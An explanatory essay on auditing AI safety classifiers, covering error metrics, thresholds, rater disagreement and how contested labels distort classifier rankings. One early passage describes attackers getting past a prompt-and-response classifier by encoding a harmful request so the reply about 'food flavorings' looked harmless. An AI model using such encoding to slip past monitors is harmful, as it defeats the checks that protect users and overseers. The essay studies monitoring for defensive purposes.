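# Telling Model Failure from Label Uncertainty in Audits of Safety Classifiers

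## What does a safety classifier's error rate measure?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as safe or unsafe under a policy, which is a written set of rules about what people and AI systems may say or do. Some classifiers are small models that do only this, while others are general language models with the policy in their prompt. Companies also call them monitors, guards or moderation models. An auditor tests a classifier by running it on a set of items and comparing each verdict with a reference label, which is the label the auditor treats as correct. The error rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the reference label.

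A safety classifier's error rate measures how often its output differs from the reference label. This works well when everybody agrees on the right label. But careful people disagree on many safety questions, and then a mismatch may come from a classifier error, a rater's mistake, a gap in the policy or a real disagreement about what counts as harmful. The error rate counts all of these together, so an auditor has to separate them to fix the classifier or decide whether it is fit to use.

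### What the classifiers screen

Social media posts are the oldest job. A platform passes each post to a moderation model and hides or removes what the model flags. Verdicts can differ a lot from one model to the next: Fasching and Lelkes, at the Annenberg School for Communication, ran seven systems on identical hate speech, and some flagged content that others accepted. (The systems were of the GPT-4o generation, so the size of the gaps may have changed since.)

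Classifiers began judging prompts and responses later, with chatbots. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the filters the AI company puts around its Claude models. These filters learn from synthetic examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The original version judged prompts and responses separately. Attackers got past it by setting up a code in the prompt, so that a response about "food flavorings" looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the response. The newer version reads the prompt and response together.

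When an AI agent can run commands or send files on a user's behalf, a safety classifier can also check each action before the agent takes it.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first give each item a score, often a probability that the item is unsafe. Items that score above a threshold get flagged, and the rest pass. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

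Choosing a classifier's threshold means weighing blocked harmless requests against missed harmful ones. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic describes this setting as a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests, close to the harmful ones, that the classifier blocks out of caution. By that account, the benign requests in the band are false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition excludes a harmless biology question inside the margin, because the company meant to block the margin. The same block can therefore count as an error under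 one definition and as correct operation under the other, even when everyone agrees that the question is harmless.

The threshold can also vary by user. Anthropic may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies, and remove the extra filtering after a period with few or no violations.

Systems also differ in what happens after a flag. On Fable 5 at launch, a less capable model answered the flagged query. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to help and the conversation continues. In the newer constitutional classifiers, a flag from the low-compute first stage only sends the exchange to a stronger second stage. A 5% false-positive rate would do little damage in that first stage but would be very frustrating in a filter that refuses outright.

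### The standard metrics

Auditors mostly report some selection from six quantities. In all of them, "safe" and "unsafe" mean that the *reference label* is safe or unsafe.

- A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe item that the classifier flags; the false-positive rate is the share of safe items it flags.
- A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe item that the classifier lets through.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe.
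- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.
- ROC AUC is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one, so it depends on no particular threshold.

Precision depends heavily on how rare unsafe content is. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is unsafe, and a classifier has 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million conversations, it flags 780 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 9,990 safe ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the same classifier would have nearly 99% precision.

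The proportion of harmful content in a test set is often very different from that in real use. For a classifier that detects nuclear-weapons queries, Anthropic reported a 94.8% detection rate, no false positives and 96.2% overall accuracy. These figures are consistent only if about three quarters of the test items were weapons queries, which are rare in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the test used about that many, roughly 80 were harmless, and finding no false positives among 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get about 30,000 false positives a day.

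People also disagree about which metric should matter most. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 open models on 79,331 samples, argues that recall should matter most because missing harmful content is the greater risk. But a model can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

In *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign, and collected flag-or-pass verdicts on them from six general language models, four dedicated guards and three further models for reference. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the benign ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but flagged only 10% of the benign ones.

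Those two models also differ in accuracy (54% and 68%), so anyone looking at the accuracy column would at least know that something separates them. A more awkward pair sits near the top of the table:

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |

Less than a point of accuracy separates them, and one makes twice as many misses as false alarms while the other does the reverse. (Hu keeps both out of the main ranking, since each had a single run and Qwen2.5-32B ran at mixed numerical precision. The exact figures deserve some slack.)

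Which one to deploy depends on what the mistakes cost. Hu writes the expected cost as

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With the table's numbers and λ = 1, gpt-5.4-mini is cheaper until about 45% of traffic is harmful. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the crossover drops to about 8%.

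Some of the errors in this benchmark are model failures unrelated to anyone's view of harm. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and re-ran four models on three of the benchmarks. The dominant type of error reversed in four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of everyday moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the bad actions to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

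Other errors are harder to attribute to the model. ShieldGemma 9B, a dedicated guard, missed half of the harmful items, but its own policy covers only four types of harm and some of the benchmarks cover many more, so it might do much better if scored against its own policy. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes guard benchmarks more generally because they often rest on ad hoc lists of risks with no standard policy behind them, and because one risk category can mean different things in different domains. Policies also change after items are labelled. When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025 on a moderation set from 2022, it used its internal policies and had to adapt one of them to account for a later change. Hu keeps each benchmark's original labels and reports results separately for each benchmark. This avoids inventing a single policy for all of them, but every score still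 depends on the original labellers' decisions.

### Where reference labels come from

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Answering it requires a judgment of what the right thing is, which usually comes from a single rater, a majority vote, experts or a stronger model.

The cheapest way to label an item is to have one person read it and the policy and record an answer. If that person was tired or interpreted the policy in an unusual way, the auditor has no way to notice.

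To produce a majority label, an auditor collects answers from several raters and keeps the most common one. This removes many slips but discards the vote count, so an item that all five raters called unsafe gets the same label as one that only three did. It also hides why raters disagreed, and the reasons range from careless reading to different views of what is harmful. Converting ratings on a scale into two labels can lose information in a similar way. In ToxiGen, one of Hu's seven sources, people scored statements about social groups from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu turned 4 and 5 into "flag" and 1 and 2 into "do not flag", and dropped the 3s, which presumably included many of the hard cases.

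Experts are the natural choice to judge technical content. For the nuclear classifier, the US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied a list of risk indicators and then, FedScoop reported, checked whether the classifier had labelled test prompts correctly. But an expert who sees the classifier's label first may go along with it in a borderline case, so this is probably a weaker check than having experts label the prompts without seeing it.

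Experts also disagree with each other, as an example from outside moderation shows. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, and estimated how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's. Before discussion, the figure was 53%, where chance would give 50%. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements in pairs, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score. Discussion probably improved the labels, but the filtering also made the test set easier. A classifier benchmark that goes through the same steps will show higher agreement for both reasons.

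A stronger model can label more conversations than any team of experts could read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, what priority it should have for human review, whether Claude refused, and in one sentence why. To score the method on Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues used a stronger prompted classifier's flags as reference labels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority.

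The 78% is self-assessment's rate of agreement with a stronger classifier. The score doesn't fall when both miss some kind of harm, and anything that self-assessment catches but the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive. This could well matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

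This qualification is easily lost. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, gave the figure as 78% of potentially violating conversations and left out the second classifier. It does note that Claude learned the task from a stronger "teacher" model and so can't detect anything the teacher can't.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which people checked a model's flags. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search contractors' conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 traced back to Anthropic's own teams or to red-teaming, where people attack a model to test it. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model may have been right that the transcripts contained dangerous biology, but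 its flag would have been nearly useless as a reference label for misuse.

Models can also check existing labels. Hu had two models from different companies relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.89 and 0.87 against the original labels. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, they scored only 0.68 and 0.61 against the original labels but 0.91 against each other. The Aegis labels may be bad, or the two models may share a reading of the policy that the original labellers didn't have, and 25 items are too few to tell which.

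### Two classifiers, one test set

Suppose an auditor scores two classifiers on a test set of 1,000 items. All raters agree on 900 of them, the clear items. On the other 100, the contested items, careful raters apply the same policy and still split 60 to 40. The auditor scores against majority labels, so each contested item carries the label that 60% of the raters chose, and the file doesn't mark which items are contested.

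| Classifier | Errors on 900 clear items | Errors on 100 contested items | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 65 | 6.5% |
| B | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.5% |

B does better on the usual score, but it gets more of the clear items wrong, where every rater would call its answer a mistake. Most of A's errors are answers that four in ten raters would also have given. One auditor might prefer B because it follows the majority reading even in hard cases, and a company enforcing a policy needs consistent verdicts. Another might prefer A because it makes fewer mistakes that nobody would defend.

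## Why do raters disagree about what is unsafe?

Raters can split 60 to 40 over an item because some read it carelessly, the policy has gaps, they hold different views of harm, or a fact is missing, such as who was speaking. These causes need different remedies. Better quality control removes careless labels, for example, but it won't change raters' views of harm.

### How often raters disagree

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five chose the same rating for only 15% of them. Comments with a median rating of "Not at all toxic" made up 53% of the total, and the raters were unanimous on 28% of those. Since 28% of 53% is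 about 15%, nearly all of the unanimous comments must be ones that nobody found toxic, and the five raters almost never all chose the same rating for comments with a higher median rating.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement over ordinary comments. Kumar and colleagues drew half of their sample from the range of classifier scores where raters in a pilot had agreed least. They also counted one rater's "Not at all toxic" and another's "Slightly toxic" as a disagreement, though both might be labeled safe if the only choices were safe and unsafe. The raters had no moderation policy to apply, so they used their own idea of "toxic". The researchers had chosen that word over "hateful" and "offensive" because people in another pilot read it most broadly.

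Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item for *DICES Dataset*. The items were conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. In the other part, DICES-350, each of 123 American raters judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their verdict on that conversation was "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. The other 104 raters' verdicts were "safe" about 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%.

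Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation in DICES-350, and the crowd's majority label differed from theirs in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts called half of the conversations unsafe, so a classifier that reproduced the crowd majority perfectly would miss 60% of the unsafe conversations in an audit against the expert labels.

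### Slips and missing context

A rater slip is a label that the rater wouldn't repeat on a careful second look, such as a click on "safe" after skimming past a threat in the last line. Quality control removes many slips. Aroyo and colleagues, for example, looked for raters who finished suspiciously quickly or gave every conversation the same label. But this kind of screening catches bad raters and misses the slips that good raters make. Aroyo and colleagues say that telling sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

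Some errors remain when a rater checks an item again, because the rater has misunderstood the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of datasets that pair a prompt with a response but allow only one label. A rater asked to judge the response may judge the whole exchange instead. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, found a similar problem when they analysed the 5,372 comments left by 637 people who rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each with its prompt. The instructions emphasised the image, yet one rater wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Better training would fix this misunderstanding, but it's less clear what to do about the raters who treated a badly rendered face as a sign of harm, since the task gave no instructions about image quality.

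Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, tried to measure how much disagreement comes from slips. Three raters had described what Reddit comments implied, including whom the implication was about and whether it was negative. For 47 English comments, the raters then reviewed their answers alongside each other's and sorted each disagreement by cause. Slips explained the disagreement on between 2% and 21% of comments, depending on the question. The raters had disagreed about whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative on 45% of the comments, and slips accounted for nearly half of those disagreements. On other questions, many disagreements arose because the question was loose enough to have two correct answers. Most of the rest came from different but defensible readings.

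The 47 comments were a favourable sample, though, because Schouten and colleagues included only comments on which the raters already agreed about the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic at all. So the exercise can't show how often slips cause the disagreement that matters most in an audit.

Careful raters can also disagree because they lack a fact that the label depends on. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote the post. More context removes this kind of disagreement. Kumar and colleagues' raters saw comments without the surrounding conversation, so some of their disagreement may have come from missing context.

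Raters don't always know what they are missing. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another project on AI-generated images, raters who answered "unsure" had to say whether they lacked the cultural context, couldn't make sense of the image or had some other reason. This follow-up question would miss a rater who confidently misreads a slur, for example, because that rater wouldn't answer "unsure".

Raters can also be given context that people who later see the content won't have. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" produced a picture of a man who appears to be covered in blood. Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful. All of them could read the prompt, but someone who came across the picture online couldn't, and some raters were clearly judging it from that person's point of view. One wrote, "Without the explanations people will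 think its blood stains."

### Ambiguity and vagueness

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways the wording of a task can divide raters. Instructions are ambiguous when they don't give enough information to settle on one interpretation, and vague when they don't show clearly where to draw the line.

Guerdan and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or a group. An American rater may answer no, because the word is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, but a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Both answers are in what Guerdan and colleagues call the valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation.

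If raters knew that William had just left a Packers game, that would probably resolve their disagreement. More context wouldn't help with vagueness, though. Even if every rater knew that a fan of a rival team had said it with mild contempt, they could still disagree about how much contempt makes a remark derogatory.

One comment from Kumar and colleagues' survey shows vagueness in real ratings. It calls someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found this very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all, though presumably they all saw the insult. With the cut-off at "moderately toxic", the comment is toxic by three votes to two. Lowering the cut-off to "slightly toxic" makes the vote four to one, and raising it to "very toxic" means the comment no longer counts as toxic.

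Safety policies have many ambiguities of their own. Oesterling and colleagues mention a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether someone may quote such language for educational purposes. "Harmful" is also ambiguous unless the policy specifies who might be harmed. Wang and colleagues asked image raters how harmful they found each picture and how harmful other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's ratings averaged 0.77 for the first question and 1.13 for the second. If a form asks only whether an image is harmful, some raters may answer the first question and others the second.

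Clearer wording can remove both ambiguity and vagueness, but it is hard to tell from reading a policy which parts need rewording. A rule can sound precise and still divide raters on the cases that come up. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the term "consequential ambiguity" for how much people with different interests would disagree when they apply a statement to concrete cases.

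Outside raters seem to need the most help with company rules. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the crowd's answers in DICES-350 with the experts', using a reliability score that is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. The score was 0.40 for political affiliation and 0.31 for harmful content, but only 0.13 for policy-specific guidelines. Both groups cited the guidelines about equally often, but for different conversations. Experts may know sensitive background to a policy that a company can't share with crowd workers. If so, better wording will only partly reduce the disagreement.

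Precise rules can also make raters agree on poor labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence in which researchers focused on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgment few viewers would share. A safety policy that banned every mention of a weapon would produce the same kind of agreement, and a classifier could score very well against it while being useless.

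Definitions don't guarantee agreement either. Kraus and Kroll gave 80 people written definitions of "subjective" and "value-based" and asked them which of 50 questions called for that kind of answer. Agreement was only 0.21 on a similar scale. Kraus and Kroll had deliberately chosen hard cases, using questions on which two candidate guardrail models disagreed.

### Different views of harm

Some disagreement remains because raters hold different views of what is harmful, which is called value pluralism. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements by cause into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), they found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. Subjectivity is broader than values, because it can include personal readings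 of a text, but values are probably a large part of it.

In Kumar and colleagues' survey, about 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and roughly a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "Extremely toxic". A better definition of toxicity wouldn't change these participants' minds about removal, because they already accept that the comment is toxic and disagree about what a platform should do with it.

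Ratings of toxicity also vary with people's backgrounds. With other traits equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important. Someone who would otherwise flag 30% of comments would flag about 44% if their odds were 1.84 times as high. But no single trait determined how people rated, so a rater's background doesn't reliably explain why they gave a particular label.

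The pattern of votes across conversations can suggest why raters disagree. Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if the crowd consistently sees a topic differently from the experts, its share of "unsafe" votes should stay fairly steady from one conversation to the next. The share was fairly steady on gendered and sexist topics, where the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither confusing content nor random noise explains the gap. This is suggestive, but a steady share of votes doesn't show that raters agree with each other. If 40% of raters voted "unsafe" on every conversation, the share would be steady even though the crowd was split each time.

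A split among raters often has several plausible explanations. In another DICES conversation, a user says that the only housekeepers they can afford are "illegals" who might steal, and later mocks foreign speech. The chatbot keeps chatting without objecting. 49% of raters called this unsafe and 43% called it safe. Perhaps they disagreed about whether a chatbot has a duty to object. But they were asked to judge its last reply, a mild remark about translation, so the split may also have arisen because some raters did that and others judged the whole conversation.

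Raters' explanations, when available, are more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to find moral language in the comments on images, and saw slightly less agreement where raters wrote about caring for others or about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust. The purity result deserves little weight because the published version of *Just a Strange Pic* reports a test in which human annotators had given the purity label to only 31% of the posts that GPT-4o marked as being about purity.

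No change an auditor makes to the data will remove value pluralism. If a company tells raters to apply its policy instead of their own views, their labels may agree, but the raters and the users will still hold different views.

### What "irreducible" depends on

Irreducible label uncertainty is the disagreement that would remain if raters made no slips, with the information they see, the policy text, and the population they come from all held fixed. It always depends on these conditions as well as on the item. For example, a split over a reclaimed slur may disappear once raters can see who wrote the post, and a split over a quoted insult may disappear once the policy addresses quotation.

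The choice of raters can change the majority label. In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Wang and colleagues (2023) report that 44% of White raters and 71% of Black raters called this unsafe. In a pool with only these two groups, where w is the share of Black raters, the share of "unsafe" votes is

0.71w + 0.44(1 − w)

which passes one half when w is above about 22%. Each group had only about two dozen raters, and Wang and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the usual gap may be much smaller. Across the whole dataset, demographic groups differed little in how closely they matched the experts.

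A company can also eliminate disagreement by hiring raters with similar backgrounds. If all the raters were Dutch, they might agree that "Cheesehead" is a slur. Their labels would be consistent, but the company would remove posts by Green Bay Packers fans, who use the word for themselves.

Rewriting a policy, like choosing raters, often means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues, who model each rater's implicit rules, discuss a requirement that AI outputs encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies this ambiguous wording has to decide whose understanding of these ideals takes precedence. The ban on offensive language raises the same problem on a smaller scale. People who think that purpose matters would welcome an exemption for teaching, while people who think a slur hurts whoever hears it would object. With the exemption added, raters might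 apply the rule almost unanimously, even though the objectors still think it is wrong. The apparent ambiguity in the labels was partly a disagreement about values, which the policy writers settled by taking a side.

Whether a disagreement between raters is reducible therefore also depends on what the person assessing it can change. The company that writes the policy can resolve a disagreement over quoted slurs by rewriting the unclear passage. An outside auditor who receives only the posts, the policy and the labels has to treat the same disagreement as irreducible.

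## What goes wrong when contested cases are scored as errors, or left out?

An auditor who can't resolve a disagreement between raters still has to decide how to score the affected items. The two simplest options are either to count every departure from the majority label as an error or to drop the contested items from the test set. This choice can determine which classifier looks better.

### One test set, two rankings

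In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 100 of them contested, classifier A had an error rate of 6.5% and classifier B had 4.5%. If the auditor drops the contested items, the ranking reverses, because A has 20 errors on the remaining 900 items (2.2%) and B has 35 (3.9%).

The full-set ranking depends on the share of contested items in the test set. If that share were less than about 4.5% instead of 10%, and both classifiers kept their error rates on clear and contested items, A would rank higher on the full set too.

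It also depends on which raters the auditor hired. Suppose that 60% of a large population would choose the same label for any given contested item, and the auditor can afford five raters per item. By chance, the majority of the five will disagree with the majority of the population about 32% of the time. If the auditor relabelled the contested items with new panels of five, A's expected error rate would be 6.8% and B's 7.0%, although neither classifier had changed.

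The score on clear items avoids both problems, but it leaves out every decision about contested content. A classifier that flagged all 100 contested items would tie with one that flagged none, even though they would behave very differently in use. Dropping the contested items also makes A look slightly better than it should, because A departs from the majority on 45 of the 100, while a rater chosen at random would do so on 40.

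### Counting every mismatch as an error

Scoring contested cases as errors makes clear mistakes harder to find. An engineer who reads ten of A's errors at random will see about seven contested items and three real failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a similar problem with an open safety classifier. Its developers reviewed 1,420 failures on an English-language benchmark and judged that 45.6% were genuine errors, 51.5% were wrong labels and 2.9% were controversial. By their count, more than half of the failures gave no reason to fix the model.

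The best evidence that bad labels hide failures comes from outside safety. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise label errors and ambiguity. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-level math word problems. With the original labels, such failures were easy to attribute to noise. On one image classification benchmark in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images that reviewers or AI judges had flagged as mislabeled. Wrong labels aren't the same as contested ones, but both make real failures harder to find in a list of errors.

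Retraining a classifier on its "errors" can also do harm by teaching it one side of a disagreement. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the DICES-350 chatbot conversations. A user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to ask and asks why the user wants to know. The experts labelled this unsafe, while 70 of 104 crowd raters called it safe. A classifier that agreed with the 70 would be scored as wrong against the expert label, and retraining would push it toward the experts' view. The effect would vary by topic, because crowd and expert labels correlated at about 0.96 on violent or gory conversations and only 0.25 on personal insults.

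That may be exactly what a company wants, if the experts wrote its policy. It becomes a problem when nobody notices that there was a choice to make. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses, reports that a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels before training, mostly by passing items that human labellers had marked as failing. The developers treat these changes as corrections, and many probably were. But any contested items among them were given the teacher's label, and the classifiers were then trained on those labels. How much this kind of retraining hurts people whose view of a contested item is overruled is still debated, since neither work measured it.

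Tuning a threshold can do the same thing without retraining. Suppose a classifier scores all 100 contested items between 0.4 and 0.6, and the majority label is unsafe for 70 of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removes 70 misses and adds 30 false alarms. If the change also flags 15 clearly safe items and catches nothing clearly unsafe, the classifier still makes 25 fewer errors in total. Its accuracy rises by 2.5 points even though it does worse on the items that everyone agrees about. If the panel had called 70 of the contested items safe instead, the same procedure would have favoured the higher threshold. This example is hypothetical, and how often this happens in practice is an open question.

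Finally, progress can appear to stall. In the running example, with labels from five raters, a classifier that made no mistakes on clear items and always gave contested items the label that 60% of raters would choose would still have an error rate of about 3.2%. A team that got below this rate would mostly be fitting its classifier to the chance selection of raters on one panel.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated a ceiling of this kind for a large set of online comments rated for toxicity. The best published model had a ROC AUC of .95 against the aggregated labels. They instead compared verdicts with individual raters' opinions, after correcting for the raters' slips. On that measure, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label would reach only .73. They did not study what happened when a team reached this ceiling.

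Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding models, slowed enough to raise the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Bad tests could therefore account for many of the remaining failures. Scores on a safety benchmark with many contested labels could level off for the same reason, although faulty tests are mistakes rather than differences of opinion.

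Forced-choice labels, the subject of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), can also lead an auditor to pick the wrong model as a judge.

### The case for leaving them out

If the label on an item is nearly arbitrary, we learn little about a classifier from whether it matches that label. Leaving such items out makes the test smaller, but each remaining error is stronger evidence of a model failure. It also makes the results harder to dispute, which matters when an auditor has to persuade a developer to fix something.

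Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* (2026), guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant program, includes the instruction "Avoid ambiguous items", meaning prompts that "don't cleanly map to a defined harm". This doesn't exclude all hard cases, since the guidance also calls for clinical and subject-matter experts to help with cases at the border between pass and fail, and criticises rubrics that treat borderline cases with too little nuance. So a test of how chatbots respond to self-harm could keep a worrying but indirect message, as long as the rubric defined a good reply, but should drop a message that might be about something other than self-harm.

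TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, shows what excluding contested cases can achieve. Baig and colleagues started with ten researchers' scores for 135 proposals. They filtered pairs of proposals for confidence and a clear gap in score, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

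The comparison between 60% and 77% was possible only because of the filtering. On the raw preferences, a human expert would have scored barely above chance, and a model at 60% might have looked superhuman. Baig and colleagues explain that they looked for cases where humans agree because they had to use human judgment as ground truth.

Even these filters didn't remove every contested case. Baig and colleagues could check 85 of the 92 pairs against the votes of researchers who had taken no part in the discussion behind the label. Those researchers backed the label on 63 pairs, opposed it on 16 and split evenly on 6. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 64% of the 63 pairs and 56% of the 16, a gap that could easily be chance with so few pairs. But on the 16, a model loses points for agreeing with most of the researchers who checked the label, so a benchmark's maker should publish the votes even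 after filtering.

### What a filtered test set misses

Gordon and colleagues object to filtering out contested cases because the deployed classifier still has to handle them. Filtering removes the hardest items and hides opinions that the classifier's users hold. If contested posts make up 10% of traffic, as in the running example, a platform with a million posts a day makes 100,000 decisions a day about the kind of post its audit excluded. The share could be higher where moderation is difficult. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of one popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

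A filter can also remove far more unsafe items than safe ones. Gordon and colleagues cite another study, of 24,000 tweets, in which a majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech but the coders were unanimous about only 1.3%. A test set restricted to unanimous labels would lose about three quarters of the tweets that most coders considered hateful. Similarly, in the ratings of social media comments that Kumar and colleagues collected, nearly all the comments with unanimous ratings were ones that nobody found toxic. A classifier could do very well on the remaining items while missing most of the hate speech that people disagree about.

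Leaving out contested cases can remove much of the data, even when the agreement threshold is modest. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine assessors rated AI-generated subject lines for messages to a mental health counselling service. The researchers removed the subject lines with the least agreement until Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score with a maximum of 1, reached 0.70. This took out 116 of the 253 subject lines, and some rating categories lost more than others. The 0.70 measures agreement only on the subject lines that remained, so it shouldn't be quoted as evidence that the assessors generally agreed.

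Filtering for agreement removes cases where someone made a mistake, but it also tends to remove cases where experts have a real argument. When Baig and colleagues analysed their researchers' discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. A model that advised on research would encounter these real disagreements constantly.

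Whether to exclude contested items depends on what the test is for. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* tells people who build their own products on its models to include ambiguous cases on which even humans would struggle to agree. This is the opposite of the wellbeing guidance, but the two are compatible because a developer needs to know what a product will do with such cases even if no answer is correct, while a shared benchmark needs a correct answer for every item.

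An auditor can also keep the contested items and report them separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has a section for requests with ambiguous context, separate from its tests on clearly violating and clearly benign requests. In the running example, the auditor would publish two error figures for each classifier, one for clear items and one for contested items.

### Ambiguity as an excuse

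When audits treat contested items separately, developers have a reason to call their classifiers' failures contested. Suppose A made 20 errors on clear items and B made 35. B's developer then persuades the auditor that 16 of the items B got wrong were ambiguous, and A got all 16 right. Without those items, B has 19 errors to A's 20 and moves ahead. Missed threats and scams could disappear from the audit record this way, though users would still see them.

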